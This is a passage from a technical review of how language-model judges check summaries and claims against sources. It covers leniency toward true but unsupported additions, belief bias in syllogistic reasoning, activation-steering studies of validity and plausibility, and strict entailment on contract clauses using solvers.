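True additions were GPT-4o's worst class under every method, though under two methods the gap was less than a percentage point. Where GPT-4o labelled 40.5% of them correctly, the other 59.5% can include two kinds of error: saying that the source supports the addition, and recognising that it doesn't but calling the addition false. For example, the researchers added "home nation of the United Kingdom" to a summary about a study of family health in Scotland. With the plain prompt, GPT-4o called the summary neither faithful nor factual. This counts as an error, although GPT-4o was right that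 the article doesn't support the phrase and wrong only about whether the phrase is true.

Step-by-step reasoning led GPT-4o to the opposite answer on the same summary. It identified the added phrase and described it as factual but irrelevant to the study, yet concluded that nothing in the summary deviated from the article, which is false support.

The same shift appears across the dataset. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o put more true additions in the "no hallucination" class, which nearly halved its accuracy on them. Its accuracy on unchanged summaries rose from 50.6% to 73.4%. GPT-4o became more lenient almost entirely towards true content, since its accuracy on false additions fell by only half a point.

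### Why true additions pass

Qi and colleagues examined 30 randomly chosen true additions that GPT-4o had mislabelled when reasoning step by step. In 19 of them (63.3%), GPT-4o answered "no hallucination", either because it used its own knowledge or because it assumed that the addition was faithful. In 9 (30%), it called the addition false for lack of evidence, and in the other 2 (6.7%), its reasoning went wrong in some other way. Because the sample is so small, the true share of the first kind of error could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 78%.

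The 19 cases also combine two causes, and the study doesn't report how many belong to each. A judge could rely on memorized facts, which is attestation bias in a new setting, or it could treat a phrase as coming from the article without having memorized anything about it.

The sample allows a rough estimate of the false support rate. GPT-4o mislabelled 78.2% of the true additions. If about 63% of those errors were "no hallucination" labels, it accepted about half of all true additions as faithful. It accepted at most 5.6% of the false additions.

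Qi and colleagues then let the judge retrieve evidence before answering. In concurrent retrieval, it searches the article and a knowledge base at the same time. In reflection retrieval, it checks the article first, works out what is missing, and then searches the knowledge base for that. Of the 19 "no hallucination" errors, concurrent retrieval corrected nine (47.3%) and reflection retrieval corrected eleven (57.9%). A difference of two cases is too small to show that either method is better.

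Over the whole dataset, retrieval helped less than those percentages suggest. Compared with the plain prompt, it raised accuracy on true additions by three to seven points but lowered accuracy on false additions by twelve points. When GPT-4o was given a description of every name in the summary, its accuracy on true additions fell from 40.5% to 25.0%. A description of Scotland confirms that it is a home nation of the United Kingdom, which gives a judge that confuses truth with support another reason to accept the phrase. The knowledge base also wasn't independent of the judge, since GPT-4o had written its entries because Wikidata covered only 35.9% of the names.

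A judge probably benefits more from being told what counts as evidence than from web search. *MISHAP-Bench* (2026) reports how closely a judge agreed with people on whether answers to questions about audio recordings were supported. Guidance specific to each question improved agreement most, while web search changed little.

### Larger models

Qi and colleagues also tested seven sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models. The smallest models gave erratic results. With the plain prompt, the model with 3 billion parameters labelled almost everything a non-factual hallucination, so it classified every false addition correctly but only 1.2% of the unchanged summaries. The four largest models gave more sensible results.

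| Qwen2.5 size | True additions, plain prompt (%) | Unchanged summaries, plain prompt (%) | Macro F1, plain prompt | True additions, reflection retrieval (%) | Macro F1, reflection retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 33.7 | 63.3 | 0.46 | 57.1 | 0.49 |
| 14 billion | 40.9 | 66.1 | 0.46 | 47.1 | 0.47 |
| 32 billion | 19.0 | 81.7 | 0.49 | 42.5 | 0.50 |
| 72 billion | 18.4 | 76.0 | 0.45 | 48.1 | 0.50 |

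With reflection retrieval, macro F1 rose from 0.35 for the smallest model to 0.50 at 32 billion parameters and stayed there at 72 billion. With retrieval, the 7-billion model did best on true additions. With the plain prompt, the two largest models got fewer than half as many true additions right as the 14-billion model. These results don't support the researchers' claim that larger models improved particularly on true additions.

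A larger model stores more facts, so it has more chances to mistake one of them for a fact in the article. That would explain the drop, and the higher scores on unchanged summaries also suggest that the larger models answered "no hallucination" more readily. But these results cover only one family of models from 2024, and the accuracy figures don't show which wrong label the models gave.

### Weaknesses of the design

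Every addition in FHSumBench is an appositive, a descriptive phrase placed next to a name. Summaries with a true addition average 29 words, while unchanged ones average 20. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on such items could learn the pattern without learning the task. A judge that was not trained on them might still let "Belfast, a city of the United Kingdom" pass because, like human readers, it takes the phrase as help with the name. It might be stricter about the word "physics" in the claim about Marie Curie's conference, because that word is part of the event the claim reports.

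Older human annotations provide a partial check, because they cover additions that models made while summarizing. In 2020, Maynez and colleagues published labels for machine-written summaries of articles from XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. Annotators marked unsupported content and recorded whether it was true. Cao and colleagues added labels for individual names in 2022. In the version of the 2020 data that Qi and colleagues used, 92% of the 912 summaries were non-factual hallucinations, leaving about 70 with true additions.

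On those 70 or so summaries, GPT-4o was right 50.0% of the time with the plain prompt and 25.7% when reasoning step by step. The drop is similar to the one on FHSumBench, so appositives can't fully explain it. Retrieval did far worse here than on FHSumBench. GPT-4o got none of the true additions right with concurrent retrieval and 2.4% with reflection retrieval, so the modest gains on FHSumBench may not hold on other data.

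The double verdict is harder to defend because a judge that is right about support is still marked wrong if it errs about truth, as with Scotland. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), which tests answers to geographic questions, uses a better method. It rates separately whether each claim comes from the supplied text and whether it is correct, and has a category called "recall" for correct or defensible outside knowledge. A benchmark of judges that reported the two ratings separately would give a false support rate directly.

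Other additions would also be more realistic. *PrefixNLI* (2025) uses a language model to alter summaries, and one of its prompts is for adding an inference that the document doesn't state but that "sounds plausible and is difficult to detect". The addition of "physics" fits that description well. Training judges on artificial errors of this kind can also make them stricter.

### Additions that do no harm

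Few readers would complain about a summary that told them Belfast is in the United Kingdom. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, make room for this view in a dataset of summaries by ten models. Their annotators could label unsupported content in three ways:

- *Benign* content is clearly a hallucination, but world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it, so a reader would find it acceptable or even welcome.
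- *Questionable* content is a hallucination to some people and not to others.
- *Unwanted* content is a clear hallucination that is not benign.

Each summary received the worst label given to any part of it. On that measure, 21% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries and 13% of GPT-4o's contained nothing worse than a benign addition. The dataset includes only summaries on which automatic detectors tended to disagree, so these shares would probably differ in ordinary use.

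The labels were hard to apply. Agreement between annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), was 0.75 for summaries that were either consistent with the source or unwanted. It fell to 0.58 when "questionable" became a separate class and "benign" counted as consistent. Most annotators were specialists in hallucination detection, and they had already discussed their disagreements.

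When scoring judges, FaithBench counts only unwanted and questionable content as hallucination. A judge that accepts a benign addition is therefore marked correct on FaithBench but wrong on FHSumBench. The best judge on FaithBench, GPT-4 Turbo, had a balanced accuracy of 58%, compared with 50% for guessing. The score is low partly because the summaries were chosen to be difficult, and it doesn't measure how often judges accept true additions.

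Human writers add true context too. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five models on five datasets. On SciNews, where the instructions invited writers to explain technical terms, the human summaries scored below the models' average when checked against the source alone. Their scores recovered when the researchers checked the claims against outside knowledge. The researchers conclude that people more often add context on purpose, while models more often make it up, and that a check against the source alone penalises both.

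On the other four datasets, however, the instructions forbade adding anything, and in some tasks even a true departure from the source can do harm. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Factuality*, give the example of a teacher who asks a model to summarise a student's essay. The student has written that Confucius was an American philosopher of the Civil War period, but the summary corrects his nationality and era, so the teacher never sees the mistake. In this example the model corrects the source as it writes, whereas FHSumBench tests a judge on additions to a summary it reads, but in both cases a true statement misleads the reader about what the source says.

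Whether an addition is harmless depends on what the summary is for and whether the addition is true, and a judge can't learn either from the source. It is safer for the judge to report that the source doesn't support the addition and let the user decide whether that matters.

### Newer judges

Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, try to replace "benign" with categories that annotators can apply consistently and that don't depend on how much a reader welcomes the added sentence. A summary sentence is *Out-Dependent* if the source document does not entail it alone but does when combined with outside knowledge of the world. It is *Fabricated* if the source does not entail it even with outside knowledge, and does not contradict it either.

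In one of their examples, the source says the Booker Prize is in its 46th year, and the summary calls it the 2014 prize. A reader has to know when the prize began to work out the year, so the summary's sentence is Out-Dependent. All of FaithBench's annotators had marked it as consistent with the source, so specialists can also accept true facts that the source does not state.

Ding and colleagues built the VeriGray dataset by labelling 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries. About 9% of the sentences were Out-Dependent and 12% were Fabricated, a far more even split than in the summaries from 2020. In GPT-5's summaries, 6% of sentences were unfaithful and 16% were Out-Dependent or ambiguous. Ambiguous sentences were rare across the dataset. As summarising models make fewer things up, true additions become a larger share of what a judge needs to catch.

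They then asked several models to judge the sentences, with a prompt that defined Out-Dependent and offered it as an answer, so a judge could flag a true addition without calling it fabricated. The judges still labelled most of these sentences faithful and flagged few as Out-Dependent. This was also true of GPT-5, even when it could search the web pages that the annotators had used as evidence. Those pages made its Out-Dependent labels more accurate, but it found no more of the sentences. This is strong evidence that the problem persisted after GPT-4o. The objection about appositives doesn't apply here, because these additions came up naturally in summaries.

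GPT-5 did better on sentences that had no outside support. It caught 71% of the Fabricated and contradictory sentences, compared with 21% for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model. However, about three in ten of the sentences GPT-5 flagged in this comparison were faithful.

The 2026 evidence about model judges is less direct. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had nine models turn lists of facts about Czech and Slovak topics into sentences. Some lists were true, some contained invented names, and others had real names in the wrong places. People and model judges then rated how faithful the sentences were to the lists, from 1 to 5. On 648 outputs, the judge Kimi K3 gave scores 0.35 points higher than the human raters when the list was true, 0.25 higher when it contained invented names, and 0.16 higher when it had real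 names in the wrong places.

Kimi K3 scored true content slightly higher, by about a fifth of a point. Kochelka and colleagues didn't separate true additions from other faults, so the gap could come from leniency about omissions or garbled facts. They also found that the judges did not mark down sentences the judges believed to be counterfactual any more than people did, which is some evidence against memory as the cause.

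Some current checkers make the opposite error. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) reports a small trial of RAGAS, a tool that checks answers claim by claim, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as its model. RAGAS flagged unsupported content in all 20 responses, including five in which the study's author had found none. It treated advice, sums calculated from figures in the source, and the statement "I don't have that information" as unsupported.

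## How plausible conclusions come to be judged valid

GPT-4o's leniency towards true additions resembles a much older finding about logic, which psychologists call *belief bias*. People and language models accept an invalid argument more readily when they believe its conclusion. An argument is *valid* if its premises entail its conclusion in the strict sense. Belief bias is one kind of *content effect*, in which an argument's subject matter influences a judgement that should depend only on its form.

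Most of the evidence comes from syllogisms, which draw a conclusion from two premises about three categories. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) gives two examples with the same form.

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Premise 1** | All students read. | All students read. |
| **Premise 2** | Some people who read write essays. | Some people who read are professors. |
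| **Conclusion** | Some students write essays. | Some students are professors. |

Both arguments are invalid, because the readers in the second premise might not include any students. The premises don't rule out either conclusion, so both are neutral in the three-label scheme, and accepting either is false support. People are much more likely to accept the conclusion about essays.

### From people to language models

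In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) measured the effect in students at Plymouth Polytechnic. They put the premises into passages of about 80 words and asked whether a conclusion followed if the passage was true, which is close to asking whether a source supports a claim. In one passage, no highly trained dogs are vicious, but some police dogs are. It doesn't follow that some highly trained dogs are not police dogs, since the police might own every highly trained dog and also some vicious dogs.

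In the first experiment, 92% of students accepted an invalid argument when its conclusion was believable, and 8% did when it was unbelievable. Belief made less difference to valid arguments, which 92% accepted when the conclusion was believable and 46% when it was not. In two more experiments, acceptance of invalid arguments was 66% and 67% for believable conclusions, and 13% and 6% for unbelievable ones. The instructions in the last experiment said twice to answer yes only if the conclusion followed from the passage.

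In *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, Newstead, Pollard and colleagues describe two explanations for why belief affects judgements of invalid arguments more than valid ones. People may check the logic only when they find the conclusion unbelievable, or they may misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily. Evans and colleagues had suggested something similar to the second explanation, that people may feel entitled to go by belief when the premises neither establish nor contradict a conclusion. A reader judging the claim about Maria's medical conference is in the same position, because the premises neither establish nor contradict it.

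Lampinen and colleagues made the first comparison with language models. The revised version of their paper covers Chinchilla, GPT-3.5 and three versions of PaLM 2, along with people recruited online. On syllogisms, the people and all five models were more accurate when the logically correct answer matched prior belief. Worked examples in the prompt did not remove the effect. On a much easier entailment task, with items such as completing "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...", content did not significantly affect the accuracy of people or models, though the models tended to be less confident when the right answer was unbelievable.

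### How large the effect is in newer models

These results don't show what happens inside a model. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) looked for an internal cause in ten Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

Their dataset covers all 64 types of syllogism, one for each possible form of a pair of premises. A valid conclusion exists for 27 of them. The researchers filled in each form with ten sets of related categories, such as labradors, dogs and canines, once with a true conclusion, which they call plausible ("Some dogs are canines"), and once with a false one, which they call implausible ("Some dogs are cats"). This produced 1,280 syllogisms, of which they kept 30% for testing.

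They measured the content effect (CE) from the accuracy A on four groups of syllogisms:

CE = ½ [(A(valid, true) − A(valid, false)) + (A(invalid, false) − A(invalid, true))]

"True" and "false" refer to the conclusion. A CE of 0 means that the conclusion's truth makes no difference to the model's answers on average, and a CE of 1 means that the answers depend only on the conclusion's truth. When Qwen2.5-32B answered without writing out any reasoning, its CE was ½ [(1.000 − 0.609) + (0.980 − 0.675)] = 0.348.

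The table converts the accuracies of five of the models into error rates.

| Direct answers | False support, true conclusion (%) | False support, false conclusion (%) | Over-rejection, true conclusion (%) | Over-rejection, false conclusion (%) | CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.2 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 71.3 | 0.418 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32.5 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 39.1 | 0.348 |
| Qwen3-14B | 9.2 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 39.1 | 0.213 |
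| Gemma-3-27B | 18.3 | 5.9 | 1.3 | 25.3 | 0.182 |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.2 | 7.8 | 4.0 | 10.3 | 0.063 |

All ten models gave false support more often when the conclusion was true. But in nine of them, the truth of the conclusion affected judgements of valid arguments more than judgements of invalid ones, and in Qwen3-32B the two effects were equal. Most of the content effect in these models therefore comes from rejecting false conclusions that do follow, whereas belief affected the Plymouth students more on invalid arguments. A judge with this bias would often reject a faithful summary of a mistaken source.

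Step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect in most models. Qwen2.5-32B's CE fell to about 0.10, and its false support rate for true conclusions fell from 32.5% to 13.3%. But the same kind of prompt had made GPT-4o more lenient on summaries with true additions. Perhaps reasoning helps more with syllogisms because there is a standard procedure for checking them.

The strongest models make almost no errors when judging whether a syllogism is valid. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.6 each got at least 99% right, and were less than two percentage points more accurate when belief and logic agreed than when they conflicted. The average gap across the 14 models was 10.8 points, and the largest was 46.9, for Llama 3.2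 3B.

The large gaps are less reliable. Poddar and colleagues counted conclusions made of nonsense words as unbelievable, which put about three-quarters of the conclusions in that class. Their totals imply that a model that always answered "invalid" would get 64 of 82 right where belief and logic agree (78%) and 20 of 78 where they conflict (26%), which would look like a belief bias of 52 points. Llama 3.2 3B rejected 84% of the valid arguments, so its gap probably reflects a habit of answering "invalid" more than any effect of belief. The two models with negative gaps, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-Next 80B Instruct, tended to answer "valid". The CE formula avoids this problem because any constant answer gives a CE of zero.

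### Validity and truth as directions

As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called *activations*, which the next layer uses. Bertolazzi and colleagues recorded the activations at the last position before the answer. For each layer, they averaged the activations over the syllogisms that the model called valid, did the same for those it called invalid, and subtracted:

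v(validity) = mean(valid) − mean(invalid)

If activations had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 1) for "valid" and (2, 3) for "invalid", subtracting the second from the first would give (3, −2). This list of differences is called a *direction*. Moving the activations along it makes them more like those that usually precede the answer "valid". The researchers grouped the syllogisms by the model's own answers, right or wrong, to find what the model treats as valid. They obtained a plausibility direction in the same way, by asking the models whether each of 1,056 separate statements was true or false.

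*Activation steering* tests whether the model uses a direction computed like this to reach its answer. Researchers add the direction to the activations at one layer, or subtract it, and then run the remaining layers as usual. The prompt stays the same, so any change in the answer comes from the shift. Bertolazzi and colleagues added the validity direction if the model had originally answered "invalid" and subtracted it if the model had answered "valid", then measured the share of answers that flipped. Steering flipped almost no answers in early layers and almost all of them in late layers. The plausibility direction controlled answers about truth in much the same way.

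To compare the two directions, they used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) ÷ (|u| |v|)

In the layers where steering worked well, the similarity was 0.48 to 0.64 for Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B. This is an angle of roughly 50 to 61 degrees, so the directions overlap a good deal but are far from identical. For comparison, the directions for whether a request is harmless and whether one category is broader than another had similarities of only −0.17 to 0.13 with the validity direction.

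The most important test applied the plausibility direction to questions about validity. In some late layers, this flipped most of the answers, although the argument had not changed. Applying the validity direction also flipped answers about truth. In nine of the ten models, these crossed tests flipped more than 75% of answers in at least one layer, while in Qwen3-4B the highest figure was about half. Behavioural tests show only that true conclusions and "valid" answers go together. This experiment changes something inside the model that tracks truth, and the judgement of validity changes with it. The result therefore supports a specific internal cause, namely that the model represents "this follows" and "this is true" in overlapping ways.

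Part of the overlap between the directions may reflect a general tendency to approve, since "valid" and "true" are both words of approval and the researchers took the activations just before the model produced one of them. The control tasks don't rule this out, because calling a category broader expresses no approval, and calling a request harmless approves of the request without affirming a statement. A better control would ask the model to approve or reject sentences on unrelated grounds, such as whether they are grammatical.

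Bertolazzi and colleagues also checked whether models whose two directions were more similar had larger content effects. Over 57 combinations of model and prompt, an increase of 0.1 in similarity was associated with an increase of about 0.056 in the content effect (95% interval 0.010 to 0.101). Answering directly instead of step by step was associated with an increase of 0.188, but the similarity hardly depended on the type of prompt. Step-by-step reasoning must therefore reduce the bias in some way other than making the directions less similar, and similarity alone can't explain the size of the bias.

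*FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) reports that research from 2025 traced syllogistic reasoning through a model's attention heads, the components that move information between words. The research found that heads carrying beliefs about the world interfered with those doing the logic. This finding concerns a different part of the model from the previous account, but the two are compatible, since such heads could bring beliefs into the validity judgement.

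Neither account explains why training would produce the overlap. Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest that most valid arguments in ordinary text also have true premises, so models are trained on few valid arguments with false conclusions. This explanation is reasonable, but they did not test it.

### Separating the two directions

If the overlap causes the bias, reducing it should make models more accurate where truth and logic conflict. Bertolazzi and colleagues averaged a model's activations over all the validity questions, subtracted the average over all the truth questions, multiplied the result by 1.5 and added it at one layer. Every syllogism gets the same shift, so the shift contains no information about whether a particular argument is valid. It moves the activations toward those typical of validity questions and away from those typical of truth questions.

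| Direct answers | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | CE before | CE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81.62 | 82.21 | 0.348 | 0.072 |
| Qwen3-14B | 86.54 | 96.70 | 0.213 | 0.043 |

Qwen2.5-32B's content effect (CE) nearly disappeared, but its overall accuracy barely changed. CE is average accuracy where the conclusion's truth matches the argument's validity minus average accuracy where they conflict. The figures therefore imply that accuracy rose from 64% to about 79% where they conflict and fell from 99% to about 86% where they match. The model made almost as many errors as before, but they depended less on whether the conclusion was true.

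Qwen3-14B reportedly improved much more, but the paper gives the same accuracy, 96.70%, for this model with step-by-step reasoning, so one of the two figures may be a copying error. The researchers also chose the layer for each model after comparing results across layers, which probably makes the method look better than it would on new data.

In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) built a steering vector from the difference between activations that led to correct answers and those that led to wrong ones. They tested eight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on 2,400 syllogisms. When the models answered directly, the content effect fell in six of the eight. Accuracy also rose in Llama 3.2 1B, from 58% to 74%, but fell in Gemma 2 9B, from 85.0% to 83.3%.

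They also found that pushing one way generally improved accuracy on valid arguments, while pushing the other way improved it on invalid ones. A vector that mainly changed how readily a model answers "valid" would have the same effect, so this result adds to the worry about approval. When they instead used the activations to guess whether each argument was valid and pushed accordingly, the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B, which hadn't responded to a fixed push, rose from 77.8% to 92.6%. The model evidently contained information about validity that it used poorly in its ordinary answers.

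The gains carried over unevenly to other tasks. Valentino and colleagues tried the fixed steering on three models with Rulebreakers, which tests cases where strict logic and factually acceptable inference lead to different conclusions. One model stayed the same and two got worse, including Gemma 2 9B, which fell from 92.0% to 85.6%. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that performance on factual questions falls sharply as steering to suppress content gets stronger.

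### From syllogisms to sources

These experiments with syllogisms can only partly explain how models check claims against a source, because the two tasks differ. A syllogism has two short premises and a fixed form, so a model can find the right answer by applying a rule. To check a claim against a news article, which may have hundreds of sentences and no fixed form, a model first has to find the relevant sentences and then decide whether they support the claim. The best models' near-perfect scores on syllogisms are therefore weak evidence of how well they check sources, and GPT-5 still missed most of the true additions in VeriGray.

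A bigger problem is that "plausible" in Bertolazzi and colleagues' dataset means true in the real world, and every model has presumably learned that dogs are canines. The experiments therefore apply better to added details that a model has learned are true, such as "physics" in the claim about Marie Curie, than to ones that are only likely, such as "medical" when the premise calls Maria a cardiologist.

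People don't always agree about what is plausible. Lampinen and colleagues use "some students are professors" as an example of an unbelievable conclusion, while Valentino and colleagues use it as an example of one that fits common sense.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) finds a consistent direction for truth only in some models, depending on how capable they are. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the usual methods for finding such directions are unreliable, partly because they sort every statement into true or false. It adds a third class for statements that the model's knowledge neither supports nor contradicts. The claim about Maria's conference belongs in this class.

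Models seem to represent likelihood as well. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for directions that separate probable events from improbable, impossible and nonsensical ones, such as chilling a drink with ice, snow, fire or "yesterday". In models with at least 2 billion parameters, these directions sorted sentences at least as well as the probabilities the model assigned to them, and often much better. A likely addition could therefore push a judge towards "supported" even if the model had no belief about whether it was true. Researchers could test this by steering a judge along the direction from improbable to probable while it checks invented claims like the one about Maria, and measuring whether its false support rate rises. Even if it does, a judge might also have another reason to accept that Maria attended the conference, since readers ordinarily take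 a text to imply more than it states.

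## Reading unstated assumptions into the premise

Suppose the premise P is that Maria travelled to a conference, and the hypothesis H is that she attended it. P does not entail H on its own, but it does when combined with the assumption A that people who travel to a conference normally attend it. A judge that adds A without stating it can reason correctly from there and still wrongly conclude that P entails H. This error does not require remembered facts about Maria or a prior belief that she attended.

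Wang and colleagues give an example from a non-disclosure agreement, a contract in which one party promises to keep another's information secret. A clause lets the recipient use the information only for "the purpose for which it was disclosed". The hypothesis is that the recipient may not use it for anything except "the purposes stated in the Agreement". The two phrases are similar, but the clause supports the hypothesis only if the agreement states why the information was disclosed.

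Suppose two firms sign an agreement that names no purpose, and one later emails its accounts to the other so that they can discuss a merger. The clause allows the recipient to use the accounts to assess the merger, since that is why it received them. But the agreement doesn't state that purpose, so the hypothesis is false although the premise is true, and the pair is neutral under the strict definition.

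Most people would miss this, because such agreements often name a purpose near the start and a lawyer would assume that the clause refers to it. The hypothesis also presupposes that the agreement states some purposes, so a reader who sees the two texts side by side picks up that assumption. In another example, from the study's annotation guidelines, a clause allows an agreement to end with 30 days' written notice, and the question is whether it follows that the company may end it. The clause doesn't specify who may give notice, but the company is an obvious candidate, so a reader assumes that it may.

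### Relabelling contracts under strict logic

Wang and colleagues took their clauses from *ContractNLI* (Koreeda and Manning, 2021), a dataset of 607 non-disclosure agreements. For every contract, the original annotators judged the same 17 hypotheses, including "Some obligations of Agreement may survive termination." Wang and colleagues relabelled 400 examples by hand under the strict definition.

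They changed 109 labels, or 27%. Of these, 89 changed to neutral, 71 from entailment and 18 from contradiction. Another 18 changed from neutral to one of the other labels, and two switched between entailment and contradiction. Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to inferences that are legally sound but rest on assumptions the text doesn't state.

That is probably only part of the explanation, because the two sets of annotators had different tasks. Koreeda and Manning's annotators judged each hypothesis against a whole contract, which averaged about 2,250 tokens (words or pieces of words). Wang and colleagues print premises that are single clauses, and they list reasoning across clauses as future work. An annotator who had read the whole contract might have known that its first page states the purpose. The third label also had a different name in the original dataset, "not mentioned",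 which suits a contract that doesn't address a topic but is awkward for a clause that addresses the topic and doesn't quite support the hypothesis. So 71 in 400 probably overstates how often the original annotators relied on something that appears nowhere in the contract.

The researchers then built *minimal pairs*. They took examples that were neutral because information was missing and changed the hypothesis as little as possible so that the premise settled whether it was true. A judge that accepts both versions has overlooked the difference that matters. These additions brought the dataset to 610 examples. The published scores pool all of them, so they don't show how often a model got both halves of a pair right.

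One of the printed pairs shows how hard it is to apply the strict standard. The premise covers everything a party discloses, whatever the "way or form" in which the party discloses or records it. The hypothesis that confidential information may include "verbally conveyed information" is labelled neutral, while the version with "recorded information" is labelled entailment. But even the strict definition lets a judge use the meanings of words, and speaking is a way of disclosing something, so the first hypothesis seems as well supported as the second.

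Trained annotators also found the line hard to draw. Two of them agreed on 81.0% of labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.627. Kappa discounts the agreement expected by chance, which these figures put at about 49%:

κ = (0.81 − 0.49) ÷ (1 − 0.49) ≈ 0.63

Most of the disagreements were between entailment and neutral, and a logician settled them. A difference of a few points between two models on this dataset is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

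### How often models supply the missing step

The five models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, to Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 2026. The simplest of four methods used the annotators' own guidelines as the prompt. These asked for "strict textual entailment, not general plausibility" and ruled out legal knowledge and common business practice. They included a warning example in which the premise says a provider may terminate an agreement and the hypothesis adds that it must give advance notice. The models were therefore clearly told not to fill gaps, although the guidelines also mentioned "reasonable implications", which leaves some room to do so.

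All five models still read unstated assumptions into the premise. The study reports the neutral pairs that each model labelled as entailment as a share of all items. Dividing that figure by the share of items that are neutral gives the false support rate on neutral pairs, but the study is inconsistent about how many items there are. It gives 295 neutral examples and a baseline accuracy of 48% for always choosing the most common label, which matches 295 out of 610, but its table of labels adds up to 500. The rates below are given for both totals.

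| Simple prompt | Neutral labelled entailment, % of all items | False support rate if 295 of 610 are neutral (%) | False support rate if 295 of 500 are neutral (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.1 | 25 | 21 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.4 | 36 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.3 | 42 | 34 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 25.9 | 54 | 44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.4 | 63 | 52 |

The lower rates are probably more accurate. With another prompt, the neutral pairs that Llama mislabelled made up 55% of all items, so more than 48% of the items must have been neutral. By either set of rates, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted at least a third of the neutral hypotheses and Llama at least half.

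If these errors only reflected pairs on which people also disagree, the models should err in both directions at similar rates. Claude labelled 20.3% of all items as entailment when the right answer was neutral, but only 2.5% as neutral when the right answer was entailment. The label counts include about twice as many neutral pairs as entailed ones, which is not enough to explain an eightfold gap. DeepSeek's errors were much more balanced, at 12.1% and 9.8%. Because there were fewer entailed pairs, it rejected them at a higher rate than it accepted neutral ones.

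The contract results also can't be generalized to other material. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), researchers checked a model's labels for 80 claims that other programs had extracted from sentences. They disagreed with only five labels, three of which marked unsupported claims as supported. One of those three claims misidentified what "These technologies" referred to in the source. The model skipped a step here too by accepting that guess, but extracted claims usually stay close to their source sentences and leave fewer such gaps than contract clauses do.

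### Formal logic and a solver

One remedy for hidden assumptions is to make the model write everything down in formal logic, where a missing step is visible. The other three methods in the contract study attempt this.

In the *structured* method, the model received instructions for translating the texts into logic but had to answer directly with a label. In *LLM-based formal reasoning*, it first translated the premise and hypothesis into formulas, then predicted the label a solver would return. The last method ran a real solver, Z3, which checks whether a set of formulas can all be true together. Z3 was run on the premise with the hypothesis, then on the premise with the hypothesis negated, and the two results together give the label under the strict definition.

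Z3 would handle the purpose clause well because it uses no background knowledge of what contracts usually say. Given a faithful translation, it would find a case in which the agreement doesn't state the purpose of the disclosure, and return neutral.

The structured prompt made false support more common in all five models. It rose from 20.3% to 28.9% of all items for Claude, and from 30.4% to 42.9% for Llama. This is probably because the prompt told models to write out the assumptions of the legal context, which they could then easily treat as part of the premise.

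The next table compares the simple prompt with the two methods that produce formulas. Both error counts include only confusions between entailment and neutral.

| % of all items | Simple: false support | Simple: over-rejection | Formal reasoning: false support | Formal reasoning: over-rejection | Z3: false support | Z3: over-rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.3 | 2.5 | 8.9 | 6.5 | 3.9 | 5.4 |
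| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.1 | 9.8 | 2.9 | 26.2 | 1.1 | 21.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.4 | 6.5 | 7.4 | 17.9 | 8.2 | 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 25.9 | 1.3 | 15.4 | 9.6 | 12.6 | 14.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.4 | 4.2 | 18.8 | 6.7 | 11.3 | 27.3 |

Some of these figures are unreliable. The Z3 errors for Claude and Llama and the formal reasoning errors for DeepSeek and Llama don't match the accuracies that the study reports elsewhere. The figures for GPT-OSS-120B fit better. With formal reasoning, its false support fell by 10.0 points and its over-rejection rose by 11.4 points, so its accuracy barely changed, from 66.0% to 65.3%. If the published label counts are right, the model with formal reasoning rejected more than half of the hypotheses that the premises supported.

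Claude's accuracy rose from 63.1% to 83.0% with formal reasoning, because false support fell by more than over-rejection rose and it labelled fewer neutral pairs as contradictions. With Z3, its accuracy was 74.5%. None of the other four models gained more than about four points from formal reasoning, and all four did worse with Z3 than with the simple prompt.

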